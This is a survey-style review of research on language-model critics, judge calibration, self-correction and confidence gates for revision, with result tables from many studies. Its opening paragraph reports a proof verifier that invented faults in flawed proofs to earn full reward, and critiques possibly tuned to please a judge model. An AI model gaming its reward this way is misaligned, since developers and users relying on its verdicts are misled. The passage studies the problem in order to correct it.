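*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the faults named in a critique were real. Its verifier listed the faults in a mathematical proof and gave the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When only the score was rewarded, the verifier could invent faults in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second model, on experts' ratings of critiques, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Adding this judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the proof scores. But the second model also produced the quality figures,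 so part of the gain may come from critiques written to score well with that model.

Human ratings can serve as a standard where nobody knows the true answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics and related subjects. Experts rated how central the attacked point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, and whether the critique's claims were correct, among other things. One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated the strength of this critique between 0 and 0.1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, while Anthropic's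 Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

Testing the calibration of a critique would require the critic to give a confidence level for each fault it lists. Researchers could then compare these confidence levels with the share of the faults that are real.

### Confidence in debugging hints

*A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests a critic's confidence in its own advice. GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program for a competition problem and submits it to an online judge, which runs it on hidden tests. If the program fails, a critic model from another developer reads the program and the failure report and writes a hint. The critic also rates how likely the judge is to accept the next attempt, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The researchers divided each rating by 5 and compared the result with how often the next attempt succeeded. The table covers 200 problems with up to three hints each.

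| Programmer | Critic | Next attempt accepted | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 0.366 |
| GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 0.440 |
| GPT-5 | Codestral-2508 | 7.1% | 0.499 |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.5% | 0.398 |
| GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 0.457 |
| GPT-4 | Codestral-2508 | 4.6% | 0.530 |

The rating scale causes part of these errors. The lowest rating counts as 20% confidence, but fewer than 10% of hints led to success. A critic that rated every hint 1 would still have had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. The prompt described a rating of 1 only as "very unlikely", so the 20% figure did not come from the critics.

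The rest of the calibration error is overconfidence. If confidence was too high at every rating, as the low success rates suggest, the average confidence equals the ECE plus the success rate. For hints to GPT-5, the average confidence is then about 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.57 for Codestral, which correspond to average ratings of 2.3 and 2.9. Counting a rating of 1 as 0% and a rating of 5 as 100% would reduce their ECEs to roughly 0.23 and 0.39, which are still large.

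DeepSeek-R1 gave a quarter of its hints the lowest confidence rating, and success rose sharply with the rating. Llama and Codestral gave most of their hints high ratings that the results did not justify. Tabassum and colleagues suggest withholding hints when the critic's confidence is low, which would reduce the number of submissions. However, a critic can be confident because the problem is easy, so a rating that predicts success does not show that the critic can tell a good hint from a bad one.

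Judging a hint by whether the next attempt succeeds can also undervalue it, because a program may have two faults and a hint that fixes only one counts as a failure. On a separate set of 167 problems from the finals of a university programming contest, GPT-5 solved 39 on the first attempt and 85 to 90 after three rounds of hints, although the extra attempts alone would have produced some of that gain.

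### Training a critic to use the whole scale

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B as a critic. Before that training, its ratings of answers were almost useless. It read two solutions to the same problem and rated each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). It gave nearly all of them 10, and about half of the solutions were right whatever their rating.

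The training used reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward. The researchers first convert a rating v into a probability

q = 0.1 + 0.08 × v

and then pay ln(q) if the solution is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. A rating of 10 costs 0.11 points if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 costs 0.69 either way. Like any logarithmic score, this rewards an honest q, so a solution with a 70% chance of being right should get a rating of 7.5, and anything above 90% should get 10.

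Damani and colleagues showed that a logarithmic penalty can lead a model to give a wrong answer on purpose. That cannot happen here, because the critic rates solutions that somebody else supplies. The conversion also keeps q between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the penalty for any one mistake.

After training, the ratings spread across the scale, and the share of correct solutions rose with the ratings, close to perfect calibration. When the researchers added programming problems, the ratings temporarily bunched again, this time around 5. Among other changes, the researchers let the critic reason at greater length and removed the hardest problems.

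A calibrated critic can help when majority voting among samples fails. On problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong in all 16 attempts, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so that answer would win a vote. The trained critic can reject both solutions and have more generated. When it checked answers from the larger Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, accuracy was 0.77 with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used.

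The critic's written advice was less clearly useful. On the same contest, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.71 when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote the final answer with the critic's comments, and from 0.67 to 0.68 when Qwen3-8B did. The contest has only 30 questions, so the larger gain is about two questions. Qwen3-32B gained two points on the 2025 contest and lost one on the 2024 contest.

### Overconfident judges

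Developers often use language models as judges, for example to pick the better of two replies for training data. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Tian, Han and colleagues tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of replies, in which one reply is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence as a number the judge stated, as agreement among ten runs and, for some models, as token probability. The accuracy figures in the table come from the runs in which the judges stated their confidence.

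| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss, but its average stated confidence was about 89%. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternatives for both GPT models and worse for the other two models.

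The researchers argue that ECE overlooks what matters most to a developer who filters data, namely the judgements confident enough to accept without review and those doubtful enough to throw away. Their TH-Score covers only these extremes, by default confidence above 90% or below 10%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Accuracy here is the share of judgements in the extreme bands that are right, and the percentage is the share of all judgements that fall in those bands. The score is positive if the judge does better than chance in the bands, and it grows with both accuracy and the percentage. GPT-4.1 had 38% of its judgements in the bands and got 83.5% of those right, which gives a score of 15.1. The published score is 7.55. The other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so the ranking is not affected.

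The TH-Score does not measure calibration. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores zero because 80% falls outside the score's bands. An equally accurate judge that always states 100% scores 35.

The score can also stay almost the same when risk changes a lot. When Tian, Han and colleagues widened the bands to include confidence above 85% or below 15%, GPT-4.1's coverage rose from 38% to 74% and its accuracy within the bands fell to 69%. Its score rose only from 7.55 to 7.88, but the number of wrong judgements in the bands rose from 22 to 80. A developer who accepts confident judgements automatically would care far more about the number of errors than about the score.

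To improve the judgements, the researchers gave one model the decisions, confidence figures and explanations of several judges and asked it for a final decision. When Qwen3-235B combined the judgements, accuracy reached 86.3% and ECE 0.064, compared with 80.0% and 0.108 for a majority vote. The explanations therefore seem to contain information that the votes lack, but not every model could use it. When DeepSeek-R1 combined the judgements, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 68.6% and its ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.214.

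### Reconsidering only the doubtful verdicts

A critic's confidence in its verdict can also decide how much work it does. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained Qwen3-14B to choose the better of two replies, A or B, with a single token. The system then computes its confidence from the probabilities of the two tokens:

confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

If the confidence is at least 5, the model keeps its verdict. Otherwise it writes a short comparison of the replies and gives a final verdict. With natural logarithms, a confidence of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so the model reconsiders any verdict whose probability it puts below 99.3%. A threshold this strict makes sense only because raw token probabilities tend to be too high.

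The researchers trained the second step by giving the model an initial verdict as if it were the model's own. Each training example appeared once with A and once with B, so one of the two was always wrong, and the reward depended only on the final verdict. This was meant to stop the model from just repeating the initial verdict. The table shows accuracy on three tests.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
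|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reconsider below the threshold | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reconsider | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

When the model reconsidered every verdict, it corrected more than it spoiled, for a net gain of 77 correct verdicts on RewardBench and 1,233 on RM-Bench. Reconsidering only the verdicts below a confidence threshold kept about 70% of the average improvement and saved computation, because a confident verdict takes one token. A competing judge with 32 billion parameters wrote about 900 tokens per case on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. Reconsidering every verdict was more accurate on all three tests, so a second look at the confident verdicts would have helped too, though it was most worthwhile when confidence was low.

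Training increased the average gain from reconsideration from 1.9 points for the original Qwen3-14B to 6.1. Zhu and colleagues call the forced initial verdicts crucial, but their own comparison barely supports this. A version trained without them averaged 82.7% when it reconsidered everything, only 0.2 points below the version trained with them, and it did better on JudgeBench.

### From judging others to judging oneself

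Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models as checkers of their own answers, of answers from related models and of answers from unrelated ones. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts 50 of those and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 71% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 11 percentage points. Measured this way, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from unrelated models, partly because strong models more readily accept their own wrong answers. Another likely reason is that newer models already check their work as they answer, which leaves fewer mistakes for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's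 answers but 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Shao and colleagues found the same problem with proofs. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model with nearly a quarter of the reward based on how accurately it assessed itself. The proofs the trained model rated highest among 32 attempts scored well above the average attempt, although the researchers' own verifier did the scoring. So a model can learn some of a critic's skill and apply it to its own work.

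The ways of scoring a critique also apply to self-critique, because they do not depend on who wrote the answer. The problems with rating scales and bunched numbers apply too, since the experiments on confidence in answers found both. The accuracy and calibration figures are less likely to apply. The debugging critics had the online judge's verdict that the program had failed, so their confidence is weak evidence of whether a model can detect its own mistakes. The judges of paired replies could rely on one of the two being better, but a model checking a single answer has no such guarantee. The critic that Garg and colleagues trained is closer to self-critique, since it began as a copy of the model whose solutions it rated.

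CAMEL judges other models' replies, but its second step is self-critique because the model reconsiders its own verdict. It has only two options, so rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right one. On open questions, however, a model can reject a wrong answer and still fail to correct it, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually did in Tanveer's pilot.

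## Using confidence to decide whether to revise an answer

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the language models of the day did not reliably fix their wrong answers and leave the right ones alone, so a system could not simply ask for a revision every time. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 to review and revise their answers for up to two rounds, with no outside help. On school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about common sense, every model was less accurate after two rounds than before. The table shows two of the models. For the last column, the researchers used the known right answers to stop a model from revising anything it had already got right.

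| Model | Questions | First answer | After two rounds | Right answers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction improves reasoning, and Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the use of an answer key to decide which answers to revise. The key works like a perfect measure of confidence, since the model revises every wrong answer and no right ones. With the key, GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong answers in mathematics. The gain on common-sense questions is less impressive, because a model that learns its option is wrong can just pick another. So the models could fix some of their mistakes, but without the key they could not tell which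 answers needed fixing.

Two other tests further weakened the case for revision. On a constrained writing task, revision had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the researchers moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The researchers also compared critique with voting on math questions, using nine GPT-3.5 responses per question. Copies of the model that debated each other's answers got 83.0% right, while a majority vote got 88.2%.

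### Revising only when the model is unsure

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, replied that revision fails because it lowers models' confidence in answers there was good reason to keep. They ran GPT-3.5 ten times on each of 100 school mathematics problems and treated it as confident when its answers were consistent. They then told the model that its answer contained problems and asked it to find them and improve the answer.

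| Problems | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| 87 with consistent answers | 82.75% | 77.35% |
| 13 with inconsistent answers | 27.69% | 39.23% |
| All 100 | 75.60% | 72.40% |

Revising every answer lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while revising only the 13 problems where the model was unsure would have raised it by 1.5 points, to 77.09%. This is the basic argument for a confidence gate, but it rests on only 13 problems, and the model must answer every question ten times before the gate can be applied.

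Li and colleagues therefore tried a more efficient version, the If-or-Else prompt, in which they told the model to keep its answer if it was very confident and to update it otherwise. If the second answer differed from the first, they prompted the model again to choose the best answer. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of questions.

| Model | First answer | Told to find problems | If-or-Else | If-or-Else, then choose |
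|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

The gains were smaller for GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium than for the older GPT-3.5. The If-or-Else prompt alone lowered accuracy in two of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

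It is also hard to say how much the If-or-Else prompt's results depend on confidence. The model never outputs a confidence score, and Li and colleagues count it as confident if it keeps its answer, so their measure of confidence is the same as the decision not to revise. The prompt's tone may explain part of the results. On school mathematics, adding a request to find problems cut accuracy from 77.1% to 75.9%, and adding "please" raised it to 77.9%.

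*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) similarly defends revision, provided that the prompts are fair and the temperature is zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. Those conditions may help but do not guarantee a gain. Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature, with a prompt saying that its answer could be correct or incorrect, and its accuracy in mathematics still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round of revision.

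### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow with two numbers instead of one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the Confidence Level (CL), the share of right answers that stay right after revision, and the Critique Score (CS), the share of wrong answers that become right. Neither is a confidence that a model states. The Critique Score is the repair rate R in Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy, and the Confidence Level is one minus the harm rate H.

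The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test that Huang and colleagues also used.

| Model | Before | After | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers repaired (CS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% |

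GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers than Llama3-8B did, but its accuracy fell while Llama's rose, partly because it had far fewer wrong answers to correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments after losing it in the 2023 experiments, but the prompts differed. Yang and colleagues just asked the question again.

To compare models that start at different levels, one score places accuracy after revision on a scale from 0 at A² to 1 at 2A − A², where A is the accuracy before revision. A model would reach the top of the scale if it kept every right answer and corrected wrong answers at a rate equal to its original accuracy. A model whose accuracy doesn't change scores 0.5. Llama3-8B scores 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.37.

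Prompts that made a model better at keeping its right answers mostly made it worse at fixing its wrong ones, and vice versa. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama3-8B kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones when asked the question again. With a prompt stressing confidence, it kept 96.2% and fixed 14.6%. With a prompt stressing criticism, it kept 67.8% and fixed 48.7%. Worked examples in the prompt produced the same tradeoff. Such prompts make a model more or less willing to change all its answers, while a gate, which uses confidence to decide whether to revise, is meant to make it more willing to change the wrong ones.

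Training can partly teach a model when to revise an answer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on a mixture of right answers to keep and wrong answers to correct. Revision then raised its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, from 62.4% to 74.0%, compared with 63.6% to 63.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The mixture matters because a model trained only on wrong answers learned to reverse nearly everything, correcting 98.9% of its wrong answers but keeping only 1.3% of its right ones.

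### The arithmetic of a gate

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) extends this accounting to a system that revises only some answers. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. The gate sends a share T of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones for revision. Revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers it receives and damages a share d of the right ones.

The gain over keeping every first answer is again repairs minus damage, but now only the answers that the gate sends for revision count:

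gain = (1 − a) × T × r − a × F × d

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with accuracy a = 0.8, and revision repairs a fraction r = 0.4 of the wrong answers it receives and damages a fraction d = 0.1 of the right ones. Revising every answer (T = F = 1) repairs 80 of the 200 wrong answers and damages 80 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy doesn't change. A gate that sends a fraction T = 0.7 of the wrong answers and F = 0.2 of the right ones to revision selects 140 wrong answers and 160 right ones. Revision then repairs 56 and damages 16, which raises accuracy by 4 percentage points and needs only 300 revisions instead of 1,000. A perfect gate, with T = 1 and F = 0, would raise accuracy by 8 points. An attacker who raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers lowers T and shrinks the gain.

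The example assumes that revision works equally well on every answer, but it may not. Low confidence may mark the wrong answers that are hardest to repair and the right answers that are easiest to overturn. Suppose r and d are both 0.3 among the answers the gate selects, while the averages over all answers stay at 0.4 and 0.1. The gate then repairs 42 answers and damages 48, for a net loss of 0.6 points. This is worse than either keeping or revising everything, even though the gate finds errors as well as before. Testing a gate therefore requires measuring r and d on the answers it selects.

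### How informative the confidence has to be

A gate improves on the first answers only if

T / F > (a × d) / ((1 − a) × r)

Raising the threshold increases both T and F, because it sends more wrong answers and more right ones for revision. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Chen and colleagues use this relationship to calculate the lowest AUROC at which a gate is worth having, which they call the calibration floor. As in signal detection theory, they assume that the confidence values of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves.

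They also require a gain of at least one percentage point. Otherwise, almost any AUROC above 0.5 would pass, because the system could make a tiny gain by revising only a few very doubtful answers. In one of their examples, where a = 0.74, r = 0.28 and d = 0.96, an AUROC of 0.80 allows a gain of only 0.26 percentage points. Such values might occur on open questions where almost any change to a right answer ruins it.

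In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the same method gives an AUROC floor of about 0.59. An AUROC of 0.70, roughly the average that Kim and Kang measured for stated confidence in small models, would allow a gain of about 2.3 points. The gate that gained 4 points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83.

The minimum AUROC rises quickly as models improve, so a better model may need better confidence estimates even though it gains less from them. If the first answers were 90% right instead of 80%, with the same repair and damage rates, the minimum would be about 0.81. At 97% accuracy and a repair rate of 0.3, even perfect confidence estimates could raise accuracy by only 0.9 points, so no AUROC would be high enough.

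### Gates on 29 models

In September 2026, Zhang tested gates on real answers from 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The flips behind those results vary widely. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, a large net gain, but it lost 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right. In a separate comparison on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts, all of which lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt did the least harm, and prompts that pushed harder for a change added more harmful flips than helpful ones.

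Zhang's gate is a classifier trained on answers whose correctness is known. It uses only the first answer, so it can avoid the computation needed for a revision. Its inputs are token probabilities and features such as the answer's length and whether it follows the required format. The table shows accuracy under three policies.

| Model | Questions | Keep first answer | Revise everything | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
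| Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The first row is the best case for gating. Revision did serious harm overall but also made many useful corrections, and the gate let through 276 helpful flips and 106 harmful ones. For Llama, nearly all the improvement came from revision, and the gate added 0.6 points. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate lost the entire 27.6-point gain from revision. In the last row, the gate prevented a collapse, but keeping every first answer would have been slightly better.

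The gate beat both simple policies for 19 of 25 models on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also reports that simple thresholds on confidence and token probabilities alone had median gains over the first answers of 0.4 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and zero on Corr2Cause. Thresholds on format alone had median gains of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 points, respectively. These medians cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that confidence accounts for most of the gate's success.

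Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. The surviving records do not show, for every model, which settings the gate used or whether it was trained and tested on separate questions. If the questions overlapped, the gate would look more accurate than it was. The counts of helpful and harmful flips do not depend on the gate, so this problem does not affect them.

### Repaired formatting that looks like self-correction

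An automatic grader marks a question wrong if it can't find the final answer in the model's text. This happens when the model runs out of space before stating its answer, or copies a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. A revision gives the model another chance to state the same answer in a form the grader can find, so accuracy rises even though the answer has not changed.

Chen and colleagues separated this effect from real corrections by dividing the change in accuracy into three parts:

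- **Changed answers.** The program can read both answers, and one is right and the other wrong.
- **Recovered answers.** The program cannot read the first answer but finds a right one in the revision.
- **Lost answers.** The program reads a right first answer but cannot read the revision.

The three parts add up exactly to the total. The researchers applied the method to 29 combinations of model, question set and prompt, using Google's Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The table's last column combines recovered and lost answers. All figures are percentage points. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions.

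| Model | Questions | Total change | Changed answers | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

Revision can also look harmful when revised answers can't be read. With an earlier set of prompts, revisions often ran out of space, and revising lowered Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. With repaired prompts, revising raised the score by 8.0 points.

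A revision that makes an answer readable might also change the answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the reasoning that the models had already written, before and after revision, and forced each model to add a final answer in a valid format. If the apparent gains came only from formatting, they should have vanished. In the six combinations where at least 8% of the first answers had been unreadable, forcing an answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to changed answers. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. They can't say whether the remainder is real correction or an effect of asking for the answer again.

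Something similar may lie behind Zhang's results on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-72B got only 40.9% of its first answers right, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 95.7% for the same model on the same test. A gap that large suggests that Zhang's set-up cut off the model's working or extracted its answers incorrectly. If so, Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 17.4%, could have gained many points from a second attempt without finding any mistakes in its reasoning. Such errors would also explain why format features helped the gate.

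### Too little signal or too little to gain

When Chen and colleagues counted only readable answers, gates had almost no opportunity to help. The two smallest models changed their answers fairly often, usually for the worse, and their confidence was not good enough to identify the changes that helped. On ARC, a set of science questions, the best confidence measure for the 0.8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.646, below the floor of 0.836. The larger models sometimes had informative confidence, but revision changed so few of their readable answers that a gate had few changes to choose from.

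Only Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA had both a high enough AUROC (0.767; the minimum was 0.710) and room for improvement. There, a gate the researchers had fixed in advance scored just 0.5 points higher on held-out questions than the better of the two simple policies, and it was not significantly better than choosing the same number of answers at random.

They also repeated the If-or-Else experiment on 400 GSM8K problems. In 2024, GPT-3.5's accuracy had risen from 74.9% to 77.1% with the If-or-Else prompt, and to 78.5% after it chose between its two answers.

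| Model | First answer | If-or-Else | If-or-Else, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Neither Qwen model gained, and the losses again came from formatting. The prompt requires the answer to be between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. Among readable answers, the net change was zero for the smaller model and +0.5 points for the larger. In September 2024, OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original test, so nobody can repeat that test. The failed replication shows that the benefit does not carry over to every model, though the 2024 figures may still be correct.

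The main experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues added a small test of two much larger ones, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised accuracy by 8 to 27.5 points in five combinations of model and question set, but changed answers made no net contribution in any of them. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so the remaining sample was selective, and the host withdrew Hy3 partway through. The researchers could not test a gate because the service did not supply token probabilities and they collected no stated confidence. Zhang did not test the leading commercial models either.

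### Reflection below a threshold in agents

A gate may be more useful for an agent, a model that takes a series of actions, because one bad step can ruin everything that follows. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce built an agent with such a gate in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts. The confidence and the explanation stay in its memory for later steps.

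If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reflects before it acts. Prompted to address the doubts it has just described, it generates three new proposals. The system adds up the confidence of the proposals for each distinct action, divides by three, and picks the action with the highest score. If two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidence 0.8 and 0.7, and one is to go to a shelf, with confidence 0.95, the system picks the drawer, which scores 0.50 compared with 0.32 for the shelf. If the highest score is still below the threshold, the agent reloads the full history of the task and reflects again.

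The researchers tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Several samples, with a vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence kept in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection below the threshold only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
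| Memory and reflection together | 74.3% | 42.9% |

On ALFWorld, the full system turned 14.3% of all tasks from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure, a net gain of 10.7 percentage points. In the gate formula's terms, it repaired about 39% of the failures and damaged about 6% of the successes. ALFWorld responds to every action, so the agent gets new information during a task, unlike in the cited experiments on single questions.

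The threshold explains only part of the improvement. Reflection at every step did worse, but that version just asked the model to check its action, without the three proposals or the list of doubts. Sampling with a vote is a fairer comparison, and gated reflection beat it by 3.4 points on ALFWorld and 1.5 on WebShop. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 made the agent reflect more often, which improved the success rate only a little and took much more computation. The threshold seems to have helped more by saving computation than by preventing harm from needless reflection.

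A similar method works inside a single chain of reasoning. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, monitored Qwen3-8B's token probabilities while it solved the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. When confidence over recent tokens fell below a threshold, the system paused the model and asked it to look for an error. With up to 32 attempts per problem, this method solved 83.3% of the problems, compared with 73.3% when the system abandoned doubtful attempts and 76.7% when it went back a sentence and let the model try again. Reflecting solved only two more problems than trying again, so the advantage of reflection itself is uncertain.

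Reflection also generally raised the confidence that the Salesforce agents stated afterwards, often by more in tasks that went on to fail than in tasks that succeeded. Successful runs tended to start with high confidence and had little room to rise, while in some hopeless runs reflection made the agent more confident in a bad plan. These increases weaken the system's second check, because the agent reloads the full history only if its confidence is still low after reflecting.

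## How authorship and disagreement change confidence

The Salesforce agents often became more confident after reflecting, even in runs that went on to fail. This may be because the plans they reflected on were already in the conversation as their own work. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers kept an answer or a piece of code the same and changed only who seemed to have written it, or whether another source disagreed with it. Models were more confident in material that seemed to be their own, and lost too much confidence when another source disagreed.

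### A first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, studied both effects in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options. One asked whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then passed on advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. This adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose what it said. They varied three things:

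- The model either saw its first answer or saw "xx" in its place.
- The adviser agreed, disagreed, or gave no visible answer.
- The prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%, where 50% is chance.

The model faced every question in all 36 combinations.

The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b" rather than asking the model for a figure. They corrected these probabilities by temperature scaling, with a temperature of 3.3 fitted on 40,000 other questions. The corrected probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. Reading the probabilities adds nothing to the conversation, so when the first answer was hidden, the model had no record of its choice or its confidence, whereas a human volunteer would remember both.

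The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. The model never changed its answer when its first answer was visible and it received no opposing advice.

The confidence figures are better evidence of a bias than how often the model keeps its answer. Keeping an answer is reasonable when nothing new has come up, and a model that isn't shown its first answer will sometimes pick a different one by chance. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

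### How far advice should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the right size for each change. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right and q the adviser's accuracy. With two options, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right, so the probability that it is the model becomes

p × (1 − q) / [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q]

If they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the probability becomes

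p × q / [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

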